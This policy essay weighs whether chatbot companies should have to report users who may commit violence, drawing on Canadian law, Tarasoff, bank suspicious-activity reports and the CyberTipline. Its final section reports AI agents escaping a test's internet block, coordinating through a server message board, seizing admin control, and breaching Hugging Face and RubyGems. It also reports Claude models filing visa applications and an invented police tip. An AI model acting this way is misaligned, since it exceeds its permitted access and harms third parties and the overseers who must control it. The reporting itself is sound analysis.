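Canada's privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, has a similar exception for emergencies that threaten someone's life, health or security. A business that uses it must tell the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. A separate exception lets a business go to the authorities on its own initiative when it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone has broken the law or is about to. Neither exception requires the business to report.

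These laws mostly concern immediate danger, as did OpenAI's reporting threshold in June 2025. The law is less clear about whether a company can report a user it fears may attack someone in eight months. But Tom's Hardware notes that OpenAI's privacy policy for Canada allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. OpenAI was probably allowed to call the police, though it didn't have to.

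British Columbia therefore has to find a duty elsewhere, and it relies on *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 decision of the California Supreme Court. A student had told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. The court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step.

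The duty depends on the special relationship between therapist and patient. A therapist has professional training, meets the patient and can ask questions, whereas a provider has millions of users its staff never meet. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It is not publicly known whether the Tumbler Ridge chats identified anyone.

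No court has applied *Tarasoff* to an AI company. The province's best reply is probably that it isn't asking OpenAI to assess every user as a therapist would. It alleges that trained reviewers did assess this user, concluded that she was a credible risk and recommended a referral. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it couldn't judge the risk. The claim that OpenAI promised to refer threats and did so carelessly doesn't depend on the comparison with therapy, but Sharma notes that the province may then have to show that the authorities or the public relied on the promise.

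The European Union already has a reporting duty that might cover some chatbots. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. A hosting service must promptly inform the authorities if it learns of information that makes it suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is likely to happen. It is debatable whether a private conversation with a model counts as hosting, and the Commission's plan to class ChatGPT as a search engine does not settle this.

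In the United States, senators from both parties have proposed a broader duty, though not with chatbots in mind. The See Something, Say Something Online Act, which Joe Manchin and John Cornyn first introduced in 2020, would have required online services to report signs of serious crimes to the Justice Department, but Congress has not passed it. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 provides for reports of child sexual abuse material but has no equivalent for planned violence, though the Southport Inquiry may recommend one.

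### What Canada's Bill C-34 would change

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026, four months after the shooting. The Government of Canada (2026) announced that chatbot services would have to be transparent about their "reporting thresholds in crisis situations". However, the first-reading text published by the Parliament of Canada does not require every service to have a threshold.

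Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service that is available at that moment and lets them talk to a person. The section does not require the company to contact the crisis service or the police.

Under section 58, each chatbot company must submit a safety plan to a new regulator, describing the criteria and processes, "if any", that it uses to decide whether to notify the police about a user who may kill or seriously injure someone. The words "if any" mean a company could comply by stating that it has no such process. A company that has notified the police must tell the regulator how many times, which forces and in what circumstances. The public version of the plan must leave out the circumstances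 and anything else that could prejudice an investigation.

The bill's chatbot provisions therefore do not require companies to notify the police. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026), a law firm's analysis, likewise concludes that operators would have to publish their policies and statistics rather than report incidents. A future government might still try to require police reports through Section 52, which obliges companies to take any further measures that regulations prescribe for users who express an intention to kill or injure. The regulator would also issue guidelines on when to notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

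The bill is also more lenient with chatbots than with social media about preserving evidence. If a social media company blocks content that incites violence, it must preserve the content and related data for a year. The chatbot provisions have no such rule, so the bill would not require a company to keep the conversations that led it to ban a user.

Some critics think the bill already goes too far. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that companies will read section 58 as encouragement to hand sensitive chats to the police, who would otherwise need a judge's permission to see them. That is plausible, since no company will want to publish a plan under which it never reports anyone.

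The bill probably would not have made a difference in Tumbler Ridge. If the user described violent scenarios without expressing an intention to act, section 51 would not have applied. If she did express one, ChatGPT would have interrupted her and offered a helpline, but OpenAI could still have decided not to call the police, as long as it had disclosed its criteria.

On 5 December 2026 the bill was before the House of Commons heritage committee, and MediaPolicy.ca expected it to be amended (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The responsible minister had invoked Tumbler Ridge at the committee the week before. DLA Piper thinks that even if Parliament passes the bill quickly, it may take years for every provision to come into force.

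### The argument for a legal duty

People who want a legal duty to report first argue that a provider sometimes has evidence of planned violence that nobody else has. The Zhou case supports this claim. Zhou's former girlfriend had the threats he sent her, but only OpenAI had his description of the plan. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had plenty of other information but apparently did not have the chats.

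They must also assume that a provider can recognise a real threat often enough for its reports to be useful. Diab objects most strongly to this assumption. Canadian law already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse and banks to report suspicious transactions, but he thinks chatbots are different because the company has to predict what someone will do from fragments of language. People may write about violence because they are working on a crime novel, playing a game or venting. Professionals who assess threats also consider a person's psychiatric history, criminal record and access to weapons, and still find prediction difficult. OpenAI had none of that information about the Tumbler Ridge user.

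Diab is right that a provider can't do a full threat assessment, but it can make a useful report without one. The provider's lack of information is a reason to involve the police, who can check whether a person has guns or a history of violence. In Tumbler Ridge, they would have found seized firearms and repeated mental-health crises. But the police have to make those checks on everyone a provider reports, including harmless people such as novelists.

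A report is useful only if the police act on it, and the first phase of the Southport Inquiry gives reason to doubt that they will. The Home Secretary told Parliament in April 2026 that police had responded to five calls to the attacker's home and that he had been referred three times to Prevent, the government's counter-terrorism programme (Home Office, *The Southport Inquiry*, 2026). Officials considered each referral separately when they should have seen a growing risk, and nobody was clear about who was in charge. Another warning, from a chatbot company, could easily have been handled the same way. Diab similarly suggests that the real failure in the Tumbler Ridge case may have been in mental-health care.

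Even so, bad handling of reports is a reason to improve the handling. It is a reason to withhold reports only if more of them would make the handling worse. Diab fears that they would, because a company that faces penalties for silence, and none for a mistaken report, will report anything ambiguous. YouTube's head of UK public policy made a related point at the Southport Inquiry, saying that it would be impractical to refer every instance of hate speech the site removes to the police, according to LBC's *Police would be ‘inundated’ if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister asked whether he was "seriously suggesting" that the police would not want to know.

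YouTube's argument is a sound objection to a duty to report everything a company removes, but that duty is much broader than a duty to report people who seem likely to kill. OpenAI currently makes roughly 800 referrals a year worldwide, which would add little to police workloads, since the FBI alone handled about 18,000 assessments a year up to 2024. A badly drafted law could turn those 800 referrals into 80,000, and nobody has good data on how companies would respond.

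Supporters also have to explain why companies won't report enough people voluntarily. They had a strong case before Tumbler Ridge, because a referral risked upsetting users who care about privacy, while staying silent had almost no consequences for the company. The lawsuits have made silence riskier, and OpenAI now says it would refer the account it didn't report in 2025. Diab prefers to build on this with voluntary agreements between governments and providers, drawing on police and mental-health expertise. But a company can abandon a voluntary policy whenever it likes, and an agreement with OpenAI doesn't bind its competitors.

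The remaining objections concern users. Diab expects people to stop discussing difficult feelings with chatbots if they think anything they type could lead to a police visit. He also rejects a compromise in which companies would report to an independent body of trained threat assessors, because the system would still depend on constantly scanning private conversations. However, the large providers already scan conversations, and some already make referrals. A duty that applied only when a company's own reviewers concluded that someone was likely to be seriously hurt would require little additional scanning.

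Under such a duty, a company would have to report what its reviewers find, so it could reduce its obligations by reviewing less or by telling reviewers not to write down conclusions. Lawmakers would need to set a minimum standard of review to prevent this, which would bring back part of Diab's concern about surveillance. On balance, a narrow duty of this kind seems better than leaving the decision entirely to companies, provided the police have people ready to assess the reports. The case for a broad duty to report anything suspicious is weak.

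### Where to set the threshold

Whether a company reports a user to the police depends a lot on how the threshold for reporting is worded. The table applies six possible thresholds to what is publicly known about the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025.

| Report the user if there is... | Would it have covered the account? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A serious threat to an identifiable victim (California's rule for therapists) | Unknown; it depends on whether the chats identified anyone | Misses attackers who have not chosen a target |
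| Credible and imminent planning (OpenAI in June 2025) | No, in OpenAI's judgement | Misses slow plans |
| Imminent and credible risk, even without a stated target, means or timing (OpenAI now) | Yes, according to OpenAI | Leaves a great deal to the company's judgement |
| Credible risk of serious violence at any time | Yes, if the province is right about the reviewers' conclusion | Includes many people who will never act |
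| Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury (adapted from section 58 of Bill C-34) | Very probably | Includes still more of them |
| Any ban for violent content | Yes | Sends fiction and venting to the police |

Zhou would probably have met all six, because he named his target, described a method and a place, and set a deadline. Cases like his are easy to decide under any rule. The choice of threshold matters for the much larger number of people who are preoccupied with violence but have not said what they will do.

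The table is also unfair to the stricter tests because it judges them only on whether they would have caught one known killer, and lower thresholds look better by that measure. A fair comparison would count how many harmless people each test would have reported in the same month. OpenAI has the records to do this, and could apply each threshold to a sample of its 2025 bans and publish the totals without identifying anyone.

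Still, the case exposes a problem with requiring a threat to be imminent before a company reports it. OpenAI may have been right in June that no attack was imminent, since the shooting came eight months after the ban. But when it closed the account, it lost its best chance of noticing if that changed. The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI did not connect to her until after she had killed eight people. When a company bans someone for violence, it is often assessing that person for the last time, so it makes more sense to ask whether they are likely to hurt someone at all than whether they will do it soon.

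## Sorting real threats from false alarms

A provider looking for people who are planning violence is searching for a tiny number among hundreds of millions of users, so most of its flags will be wrong even if its classifier is very good. Banks and internet companies have been sending the authorities huge numbers of reports for decades, and their experience gives some idea of what to expect.

### Why most flags are wrong

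The base rate is the share of the whole population that is dangerous, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are dangerous. Precision depends heavily on the base rate and can be thousands of times lower than the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous cases that get flagged. A classifier that catches 99% of attackers may therefore flag mostly people who are not attackers.

The numbers in this example are invented. A provider has a billion users, and 100 of them are planning an attack, so the base rate is one in 10 million. The provider's classifier flags 99% of the planners and 0.1% of everyone else. That is 99 planners and about a million harmless people, so roughly one in 10,000 flagged users is planning an attack. Human reviewers then read the flagged conversations and keep 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones. That leaves about 94 planners and 10,000 harmless people,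 or about one planner in every 107 people.

By the same calculation as for the furniture importer, the classifier and the reviewers together multiply the odds by about 94,000. That would be overwhelming evidence in most settings, but here the odds started at one to 10 million.

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone:

| Change to the example | Planners reported | Harmless people reported | Real cases |
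|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 94 | 10,000 | 1 in 107 |
| The classifier catches every planner | 95 | 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| The classifier catches only half of the planners | 48 | 10,000 | about 1 in 210 |
| The classifier wrongly flags 0.01% of other users | 94 | 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 1,000 users are planning attacks | 940 | 10,000 | 1 in 12 |

Catching every planner hardly changes the precision, because the classifier was already catching nearly all of them. Cutting the false-flag rate by 90% makes the reports about nine times as precise, but a stricter threshold that flags fewer novelists usually misses more planners too. The last row shows that the number of planners matters as much as the quality of the classifier, and nobody knows that number.

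The example probably overstates how accurate reviewers would be. It assumes they dismiss 99% of the false flags, but a story realistic enough to fool the classifier may well fool a person reading the same words. OpenAI makes a little over 200 referrals a quarter, so it is evidently much stricter than the reviewers in the example, and it may be dismissing some real planners as a result.

Whether one in 107 is good enough depends on what the police do next. Spending an afternoon looking up 107 people in a firearms register to find one attacker seems reasonable, but sending armed officers to 107 homes does not. If the 10,000 reports arrived in one year, they would also equal more than half of the roughly 18,000 assessments the FBI has been handling annually.

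### Suspicious activity reports from banks

American banks must report customers on suspicion, so their system is a useful test of this arithmetic. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires a bank to file a suspicious activity report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade other reporting rules. The bank must also report a transaction of that size if it makes no apparent sense for that customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation.

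The bank files the report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial-intelligence unit. It has 30 days from when it first detects the facts that prompted the report, or up to 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the matter needs immediate attention, the bank must also call the police. It may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from liability for filing one.

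Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules risks a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both, according to the statute on govinfo, the government's document site. OpenJurist's *31 USC 5321* gives the maximum civil penalty for a wilful violation as $25,000 or the amount of the transaction (capped at $100,000), whichever is greater, before adjustment for inflation. Those sums are small for a bank, but it can commit many violations. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties that year against three companies, including TD Bank. A bank that needlessly reports an innocent customer loses little except its employees' time.

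FinCEN received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts 4.1 million for the calendar year, about 8% more than in 2024. Different counting methods may explain most of the gap, since Thomson Reuters estimates that continuing and amended reports add about 20% to the official count.

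According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether these reports were useful, so FinCEN can't tell banks which ones were worth filing.

The most direct estimate is old and comes from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks. In its survey, *Getting to Effectiveness*, participants reviewed about 16 million automatic alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept records, investigators followed up with the bank on a median of 4% of reports. That figure understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can read them in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank.

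The agencies' own figures suggest that the database is valuable, but mostly as a reference for investigations already under way. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, searched it in 94% of their cases in 2025, though only about 10% of the investigations they opened had started with a suspicious activity report. In five major FBI programmes, about 20,000 of the year's reports, or 0.4% of the total, included someone the bureau was investigating. Other agencies and other FBI programmes will have used more. In FinCEN's survey, 90% of the users who replied said that the data helped them find new leads. FinCEN cautions, however, that the low response rate may make the results less useful.

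Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000, even if nothing looks suspicious. *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (RegReport, 2024) describes a GAO study which found that law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of those reports in FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023. The government set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never raised it. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have been $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports each year since 2014. A fixed threshold in an AI reporting law would probably also become outdated and lead to too many reports.

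### Do penalties produce useless reports?

Many people in banking believe that fear of fines leads banks to file reports mainly to protect themselves, a practice called defensive filing. Takáts (2011) modeled this formally in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In his model, the government uses banks' reports to choose whom to investigate, and it fines banks that fail to report money laundering. If the fines are too high, banks report transactions they don't find very suspicious, so the government gets more reports but less information, because it can no longer tell which ones the banks took seriously.

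*Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) compared the number of reports in 28 EU countries from 2006 to 2014 with money-laundering convictions in the years that followed. Reports per head rose by almost 240% in the average country. Countries with more reports had more convictions, though with diminishing returns. But when the researchers looked at changes within each country and allowed for the general trend over time, the relationship disappeared.

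That is decent evidence against measuring success by the number of reports, but it doesn't show that the additional reports were worthless. The data are old, and a report can help police recover stolen money or prove a fraud even if no one is guilty of money laundering.

Other research casts some doubt on the idea that penalties are the problem. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authority then took action, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. *Dirty Money* (Gao, Pacelli and colleagues, 2022) found that US banks under more pressure to make profits were laxer about reporting, which attracted criminal customers. An AI company that expects to lose users by reporting them has a similar reason to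 be lax.

The relationship between companies and officials may matter more than the size of the fine. Jensen and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of the United States and the Netherlands after both gave banks more discretion. In the United States, reports increased and convictions fell, while the opposite happened in the Netherlands. The earlier researchers attributed the difference to a more cooperative Dutch legal tradition. A comparison of two countries can't settle the question, but it gives some support to Diab's preference for voluntary agreements between governments and AI companies.

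The US government now seems to accept that it has been asking banks for too much. In October 2025, FinCEN and the banking regulators clarified that a cash transaction close to the $10,000 limit is not by itself a reason to file a suspicious activity report (Mondaq, *FinCEN Publishes FAQs To Reduce Certain Compliance Burdens Associated With SAR Filings*). In April 2026, FinCEN proposed a broader reform that would let banks concentrate on their riskiest customers and activities (FinCEN, 2026).

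In its proposed anti-money-laundering rule, FinCEN acknowledges that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements*. The rule would also make it harder to penalise a bank for lapses in running a well-designed programme. JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* quotes the Treasury Secretary criticising a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation". The rule was still a proposal on 10 September, when American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) advertised a seminar on it.

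Banks' own use of AI could cancel out any reduction in filings. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to increase filings dramatically, though no one has established whether the current ones lead to useful results. Writing reports by hand has at least made banks consider whether each one was worth filing. Each report took 21 hours on average, according to a 2024 Bank Policy Institute survey cited in Consumer Finance Monitor's *Second in a Two-Part Series on the Utility of BSA Filings*.

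### The CyberTipline

US law requires online companies that become aware of child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, which is run by a nonprofit, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to Pfefferkorn's *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, NCMEC tries to work out where the reported user is and may try to locate the victim, then passes the report to the appropriate police force.

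NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports for the year, nearly all of them from companies. About 77% concerned users outside the United States. NCMEC marked just over 53,000, about one in 400, as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger.

NCMEC judged that 18.8 million reports contained enough information for the police to act on, usually including user details, images and a possible location. It put 4.5 million in a second category, for reports that lacked information or contained images it had already seen many times. Around four in five reports therefore gave the police enough to act on, though this share is approximate because the two figures add up to more than 21.3 million. More than 10% of companies' reports contained too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place.

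Police officers are much less positive about the reports they receive. Investigators told a court in New Mexico that most of the alerts from Meta's platforms lacked essential evidence, according to Digital Watch's *Meta AI flood of unusable abuse tips overwhelms US investigators*. They were testifying in a lawsuit against Meta, so their evidence may have focused on the worst examples. But in 2024, Stanford researchers who interviewed people throughout the system also found that the volume of reports often overwhelms the police and that many reports lack necessary detail, according to HSToday's *Stanford report calls for overhaul of online child exploitation reporting system*. Even a report that contains a name and a location can be of little use to an officer who has hundreds of others to read.

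Companies can respond quickly to a new reporting duty. In 2024, the REPORT Act extended mandatory reporting to child sex trafficking and to online enticement, in which an adult contacts a child for sexual purposes. In 2025, reports of trafficking rose by 323%, and reports of enticement rose by 158% to 1.4 million. NCMEC considers the trafficking figures a more realistic picture of a crime that companies had been under-reporting. That may well be right, but the totals alone don't show how much of the rise comes from newly reported crimes and how much from over-cautious reporting.

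AI has added to the volume of reports. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. The 2025 figure is misleading because Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of those reports after finding suspected abuse images in data for training models. Amazon's reports contained nothing that could help the police find an offender or a victim. A later version of NCMEC's page gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000", which apparently leaves them out. More than 182,000 reports involved people who had AI-made abuse images, or who had generated them or tried to.

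OpenAI sent the CyberTipline 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would send about 250,000 in a full year, or a little over 1% of all the reports the CyberTipline received in 2025. OpenAI says the reports covered 126,226 pieces of content, but not how many were AI-generated. Some users upload existing images to ChatGPT, and others ask it to make new ones. The two cases lead to different investigations, because a person who uploads an image may have a collection of others or access to a child.

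AI-made images are also harder to sort. More than half of the images that companies reported in 2025 were duplicates, which hash matching can catch, but somebody has to look at each newly generated image. If it is realistic, investigators may spend days searching for a child who does not exist. But they can't ignore such images, because offenders also use AI to alter photographs of real children, and NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims since 2023.

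Reports can improve quickly when someone publicly names the companies that file poor ones. NCMEC published a list of 12 companies whose reports mostly failed to show where the offence happened. The list included Amazon's AI division, xAI (which makes the chatbot Grok) and Character Technologies (which runs a chatbot service), but not OpenAI. NCMEC says that Amazon, xAI and the dating app Grindr made significant improvements in early 2026.

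### What carries over to chatbots

An illegal image is itself evidence of a crime. Once analysts have confirmed what it shows, anyone who later shares it has probably committed an offence, whatever their intent. NCMEC's analysts check an image at least three times before they add it to the list they share with companies. A bank transfer is weaker evidence because moving money is legal, but the bank has a record of who sent it, how much and to whom. A violent sentence in a chat may come from someone who is planning violence, writing a story or venting, so nobody could compile a similar list of sentences typed only by people who go on to kill.

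Bank reports are therefore the closer comparison, since bank staff also have to judge whether odd behaviour has an innocent explanation. Banks have decades of practice and know far more about their customers than a chatbot company does, yet nobody appears to follow up most of their reports. A law requiring AI companies to report on "reason to suspect" would probably do no better.

Some dangerous AI use is less ambiguous. When the hackers in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case used Claude to break into companies, the logs recorded the break-ins themselves, much as a bank's records show a transfer. The most likely false alarm would be a security firm testing a client's defences with permission, and an investigator could rule that out by asking the client. Legislators could reasonably start with a duty to report attacks that an AI agent has carried out, because the base rate of real threats would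 be much higher than under a duty to predict violence.

Some features of the two systems would work well for AI companies. Banks have to telephone the police when a case is urgent, and an AI company could do the same, since a 30-day deadline is too long when an attack is days away. Insisting on user details and a location, as NCMEC does, would also help. US officers often need a warrant to open a file that no company employee has viewed, which is another reason for human review before a company sends a report.

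The searchable archive is the most worrying feature. Tax investigators value FinCEN's database because a report that meant nothing when the bank filed it can become useful years later, and the same would be true of archived chats. But de Mello Barreto points out that people's exchanges with AI can expose intimate thoughts and relationships in a way that bank records do not. In the invented example, an archive of everything that reached the police would hold the private conversations of 10,000 harmless people in order to keep those of 94 others.

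Companies could also reduce what they have to report by monitoring less. The child-protection law deliberately does not require them to look for abuse, and US appeals courts have upheld it for that reason. As de Mello Barreto notes, Meta reports abuse images from public Facebook feeds but cannot see WhatsApp messages, which it encrypts by default. An AI company could likewise legally move its models onto users' own devices, and its reports would fall to almost nothing.

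### A specialist body between companies and police

Some people who accept these problems want AI companies to report to a new agency instead of the police. Their model is the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre of Canada (FINTRAC), which receives suspicious transaction reports from Canadian banks and decides which information to pass to law enforcement. The body of threat assessors that Diab rejects, which some commentators call a digital safety commission, would do the same with reports from chatbot companies.

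In the American system, by contrast, 464 agencies can search the banks' reports directly through FinCEN's main search tool. With a Canadian-style filter, police would see only the cases the assessors selected. That seems clearly preferable for conversations.

The agency could also do things no single company can. If several companies sent it reports, it might recognise a user who had been banned by one and moved to another. It could apply one threshold to every company and help small providers that can't afford a team of psychologists. NCMEC already does comparable work when it removes duplicates, finds locations and puts urgent cases first.

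How much this would improve precision depends on whether the agency has new information. If its assessors read only the chat that the company's reviewers read, they may make the same mistakes. But suppose they can also check police and firearms records, and this lets them keep 90% of the 94 planners and dismiss 95% of the 10,000 harmless people. About 85 planners and 500 harmless people would remain, so roughly one in seven would be a real case. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones, but they illustrate why access to records matters so much. Diab's point about judging people from fragments of language is a good argument against an agency without that access, but it is weaker if the agency has it.

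His objection that the agency would still depend on scanning private conversations is harder to answer. The large providers already scan them, but each can narrow or stop its scanning whenever it likes. Doing so would become difficult once a public agency depended on the reports, and officials would be tempted to add new categories to report, as Congress did with the CyberTipline in 2024. Those additions were easy to defend, but a future government might add categories that are not, such as planning an unlawful protest.

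Any such agency would also become a target for hackers. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reports that FinCEN took systems offline in November 2026 to investigate an unauthorised intrusion, although it kept the portal for banks' filings running. An intruder at a chatbot agency could find the names of thousands of people alongside their most disturbing conversations. The agency should therefore delete dismissed cases after a short, fixed period, even though it would lose the kind of long-term record that makes bank reports useful.

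It would also add a step, which could have further delayed a tip like the one about Darren Zhou. Companies should report imminent threats straight to the police and use the agency for the much larger number of cases, apparently including Tumbler Ridge, in which someone seems dangerous but has no date in mind.

On these terms the idea is worth trying, ideally as a pilot that takes only cases where a company's own reviewers see a credible risk. The law should require the agency to record what the police found in each case and tell the company, because GAO's work on bank reports suggests that this won't happen otherwise. The results would also replace the invented numbers with real ones. Nobody outside the companies can currently say whether one report in seven is genuine, or one in 107, or one in a thousand.

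## Detecting and reporting AI systems that act without permission

If an AI provider's own agent breaks into another company's computers, the provider holds most of the evidence. Reporting the break-in means admitting fault, whereas reporting a dangerous user means giving evidence about someone else. Several such break-ins came to light in 2026. In most of the cases involving OpenAI's agents, people outside the company noticed first.

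### How the Hugging Face breach came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, during a test of how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to cut the agents off from the internet. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report that traces how the agents got out and what its staff noticed during the incident.

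The trouble began on 8 May, during training, when an agent tried and failed to get round the internet block to finish a spreadsheet task. Four days later another agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on an internal server asking other agents for it. The server should only have supplied software packages. More agents found the notes and added their own, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through the same server. An internal team saw signs of both problems at about that time.

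On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board, but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the server, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and restarted testing two days later. The leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, even though other employees had seen it.

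The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Redwood Research and METR, two nonprofits that study AI risks, investigated independently. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated through a message board and that 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model sorts the company's security alerts, and several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company reported the attack to law enforcement. It could tell that autonomous agents were responsible, but not whose they were.

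OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It began to suspect its agents only after a security tool flagged odd activity inside its network on 19 July. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the break-in on its systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, about eight weeks after its employees first saw agents using the internet without permission.

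Better monitoring might have stopped the attack. OpenAI has software that checks for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning its models write as they work, but it wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident. The method may also become less useful, as Fortune (2026) reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's newer Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour.

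On 27 June, people saw the warning and let the test go on, so monitoring would not have fixed that mistake. OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

### What outsiders found later

RubyGems is a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May its security team announced a major attack, and RubyGems stopped accepting new accounts for four days. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI, i suoi agenti dietro l’attacco a RubyGems di maggio* reports that the attackers uploaded more than 2,000 packages of code. After sign-ups reopened, they added another 88, the last on 18 June. They also tried to steal users' access keys, but the nonprofit that runs the library says they failed. Investigators assumed that the attackers were human.

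In September the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, identified the attackers as OpenAI's agents. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for tasks it described as benign, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*.

The programmer Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that OpenAI stayed silent for four months either because it could not find the attack in its own logs or because it knew and chose not to tell RubyGems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* supports the first explanation, citing two people who said that OpenAI's employees learned of the agents' role from the Nightingale Collective. If OpenAI did not know about the attack in May, a law requiring it to report incidents it had discovered would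 have made no difference then.

A week before the RubyGems report, the same researchers had described about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

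Then Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found that the agents had been probing Hugging Face as early as 13 May. They had taken over two users' accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers. Researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents seemed to be looking for a way into the servers, though nothing indicates that they found one at that stage. OpenAI's August report had mentioned an agent using someone's exposed credential on 13 May to look for a file, but researchers told Reuters that the probing went further.

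Wiedermann-Moeller believes catching this in May could have prevented the July breach. That is possible, but OpenAI's staff noticed other warning signs in May, June and early July, and testing continued.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began searching its test records in July. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes four cases in which Claude models attacked or interfered with real systems. A setup error had connected the tests to the internet, although the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without access. Anthropic blamed the setup only partly, concluding that Claude had also tended to disregard or misread evidence that the internet was real, and had been willing to take harmful actions to finish a task.

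A wider search found less serious incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 October. The State Department said that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through its public website. All were incomplete, so officials processed none. Press accounts differ on the dates. MeriTalk places the applications between May and August 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026.

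Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, found a Philadelphia police website asking for information about an unsolved murder and submitted an invented tip about seeing someone who matched a description. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content for its task rather than trying to mislead anyone, but a detective reading the tip could not have known that.

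| Incident | Who noticed first | Time taken | Earlier sign missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems attack, from 11 May | RubyGems, the victim | One day to notice, four months to identify OpenAI's agents | An agent's attempt to get round the internet block on 8 May |
| Probing of Hugging Face, from 13 May | OpenAI found part of it by August; an outside researcher found the rest in September | About three to four months | Notes between agents from 12 May |
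| Hugging Face breach, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, the victim | Days to notice, nine days from the start to identify OpenAI's agents | Internet access in late May, the alert of 27 June and the server takeover found on 5 July |
| Visa applications | Anthropic, in late September | At least several weeks, or over a year if PJ Media's dates are right | The first application |
| False murder tip, 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | Ten weeks, then nine days to tell the police | None known |

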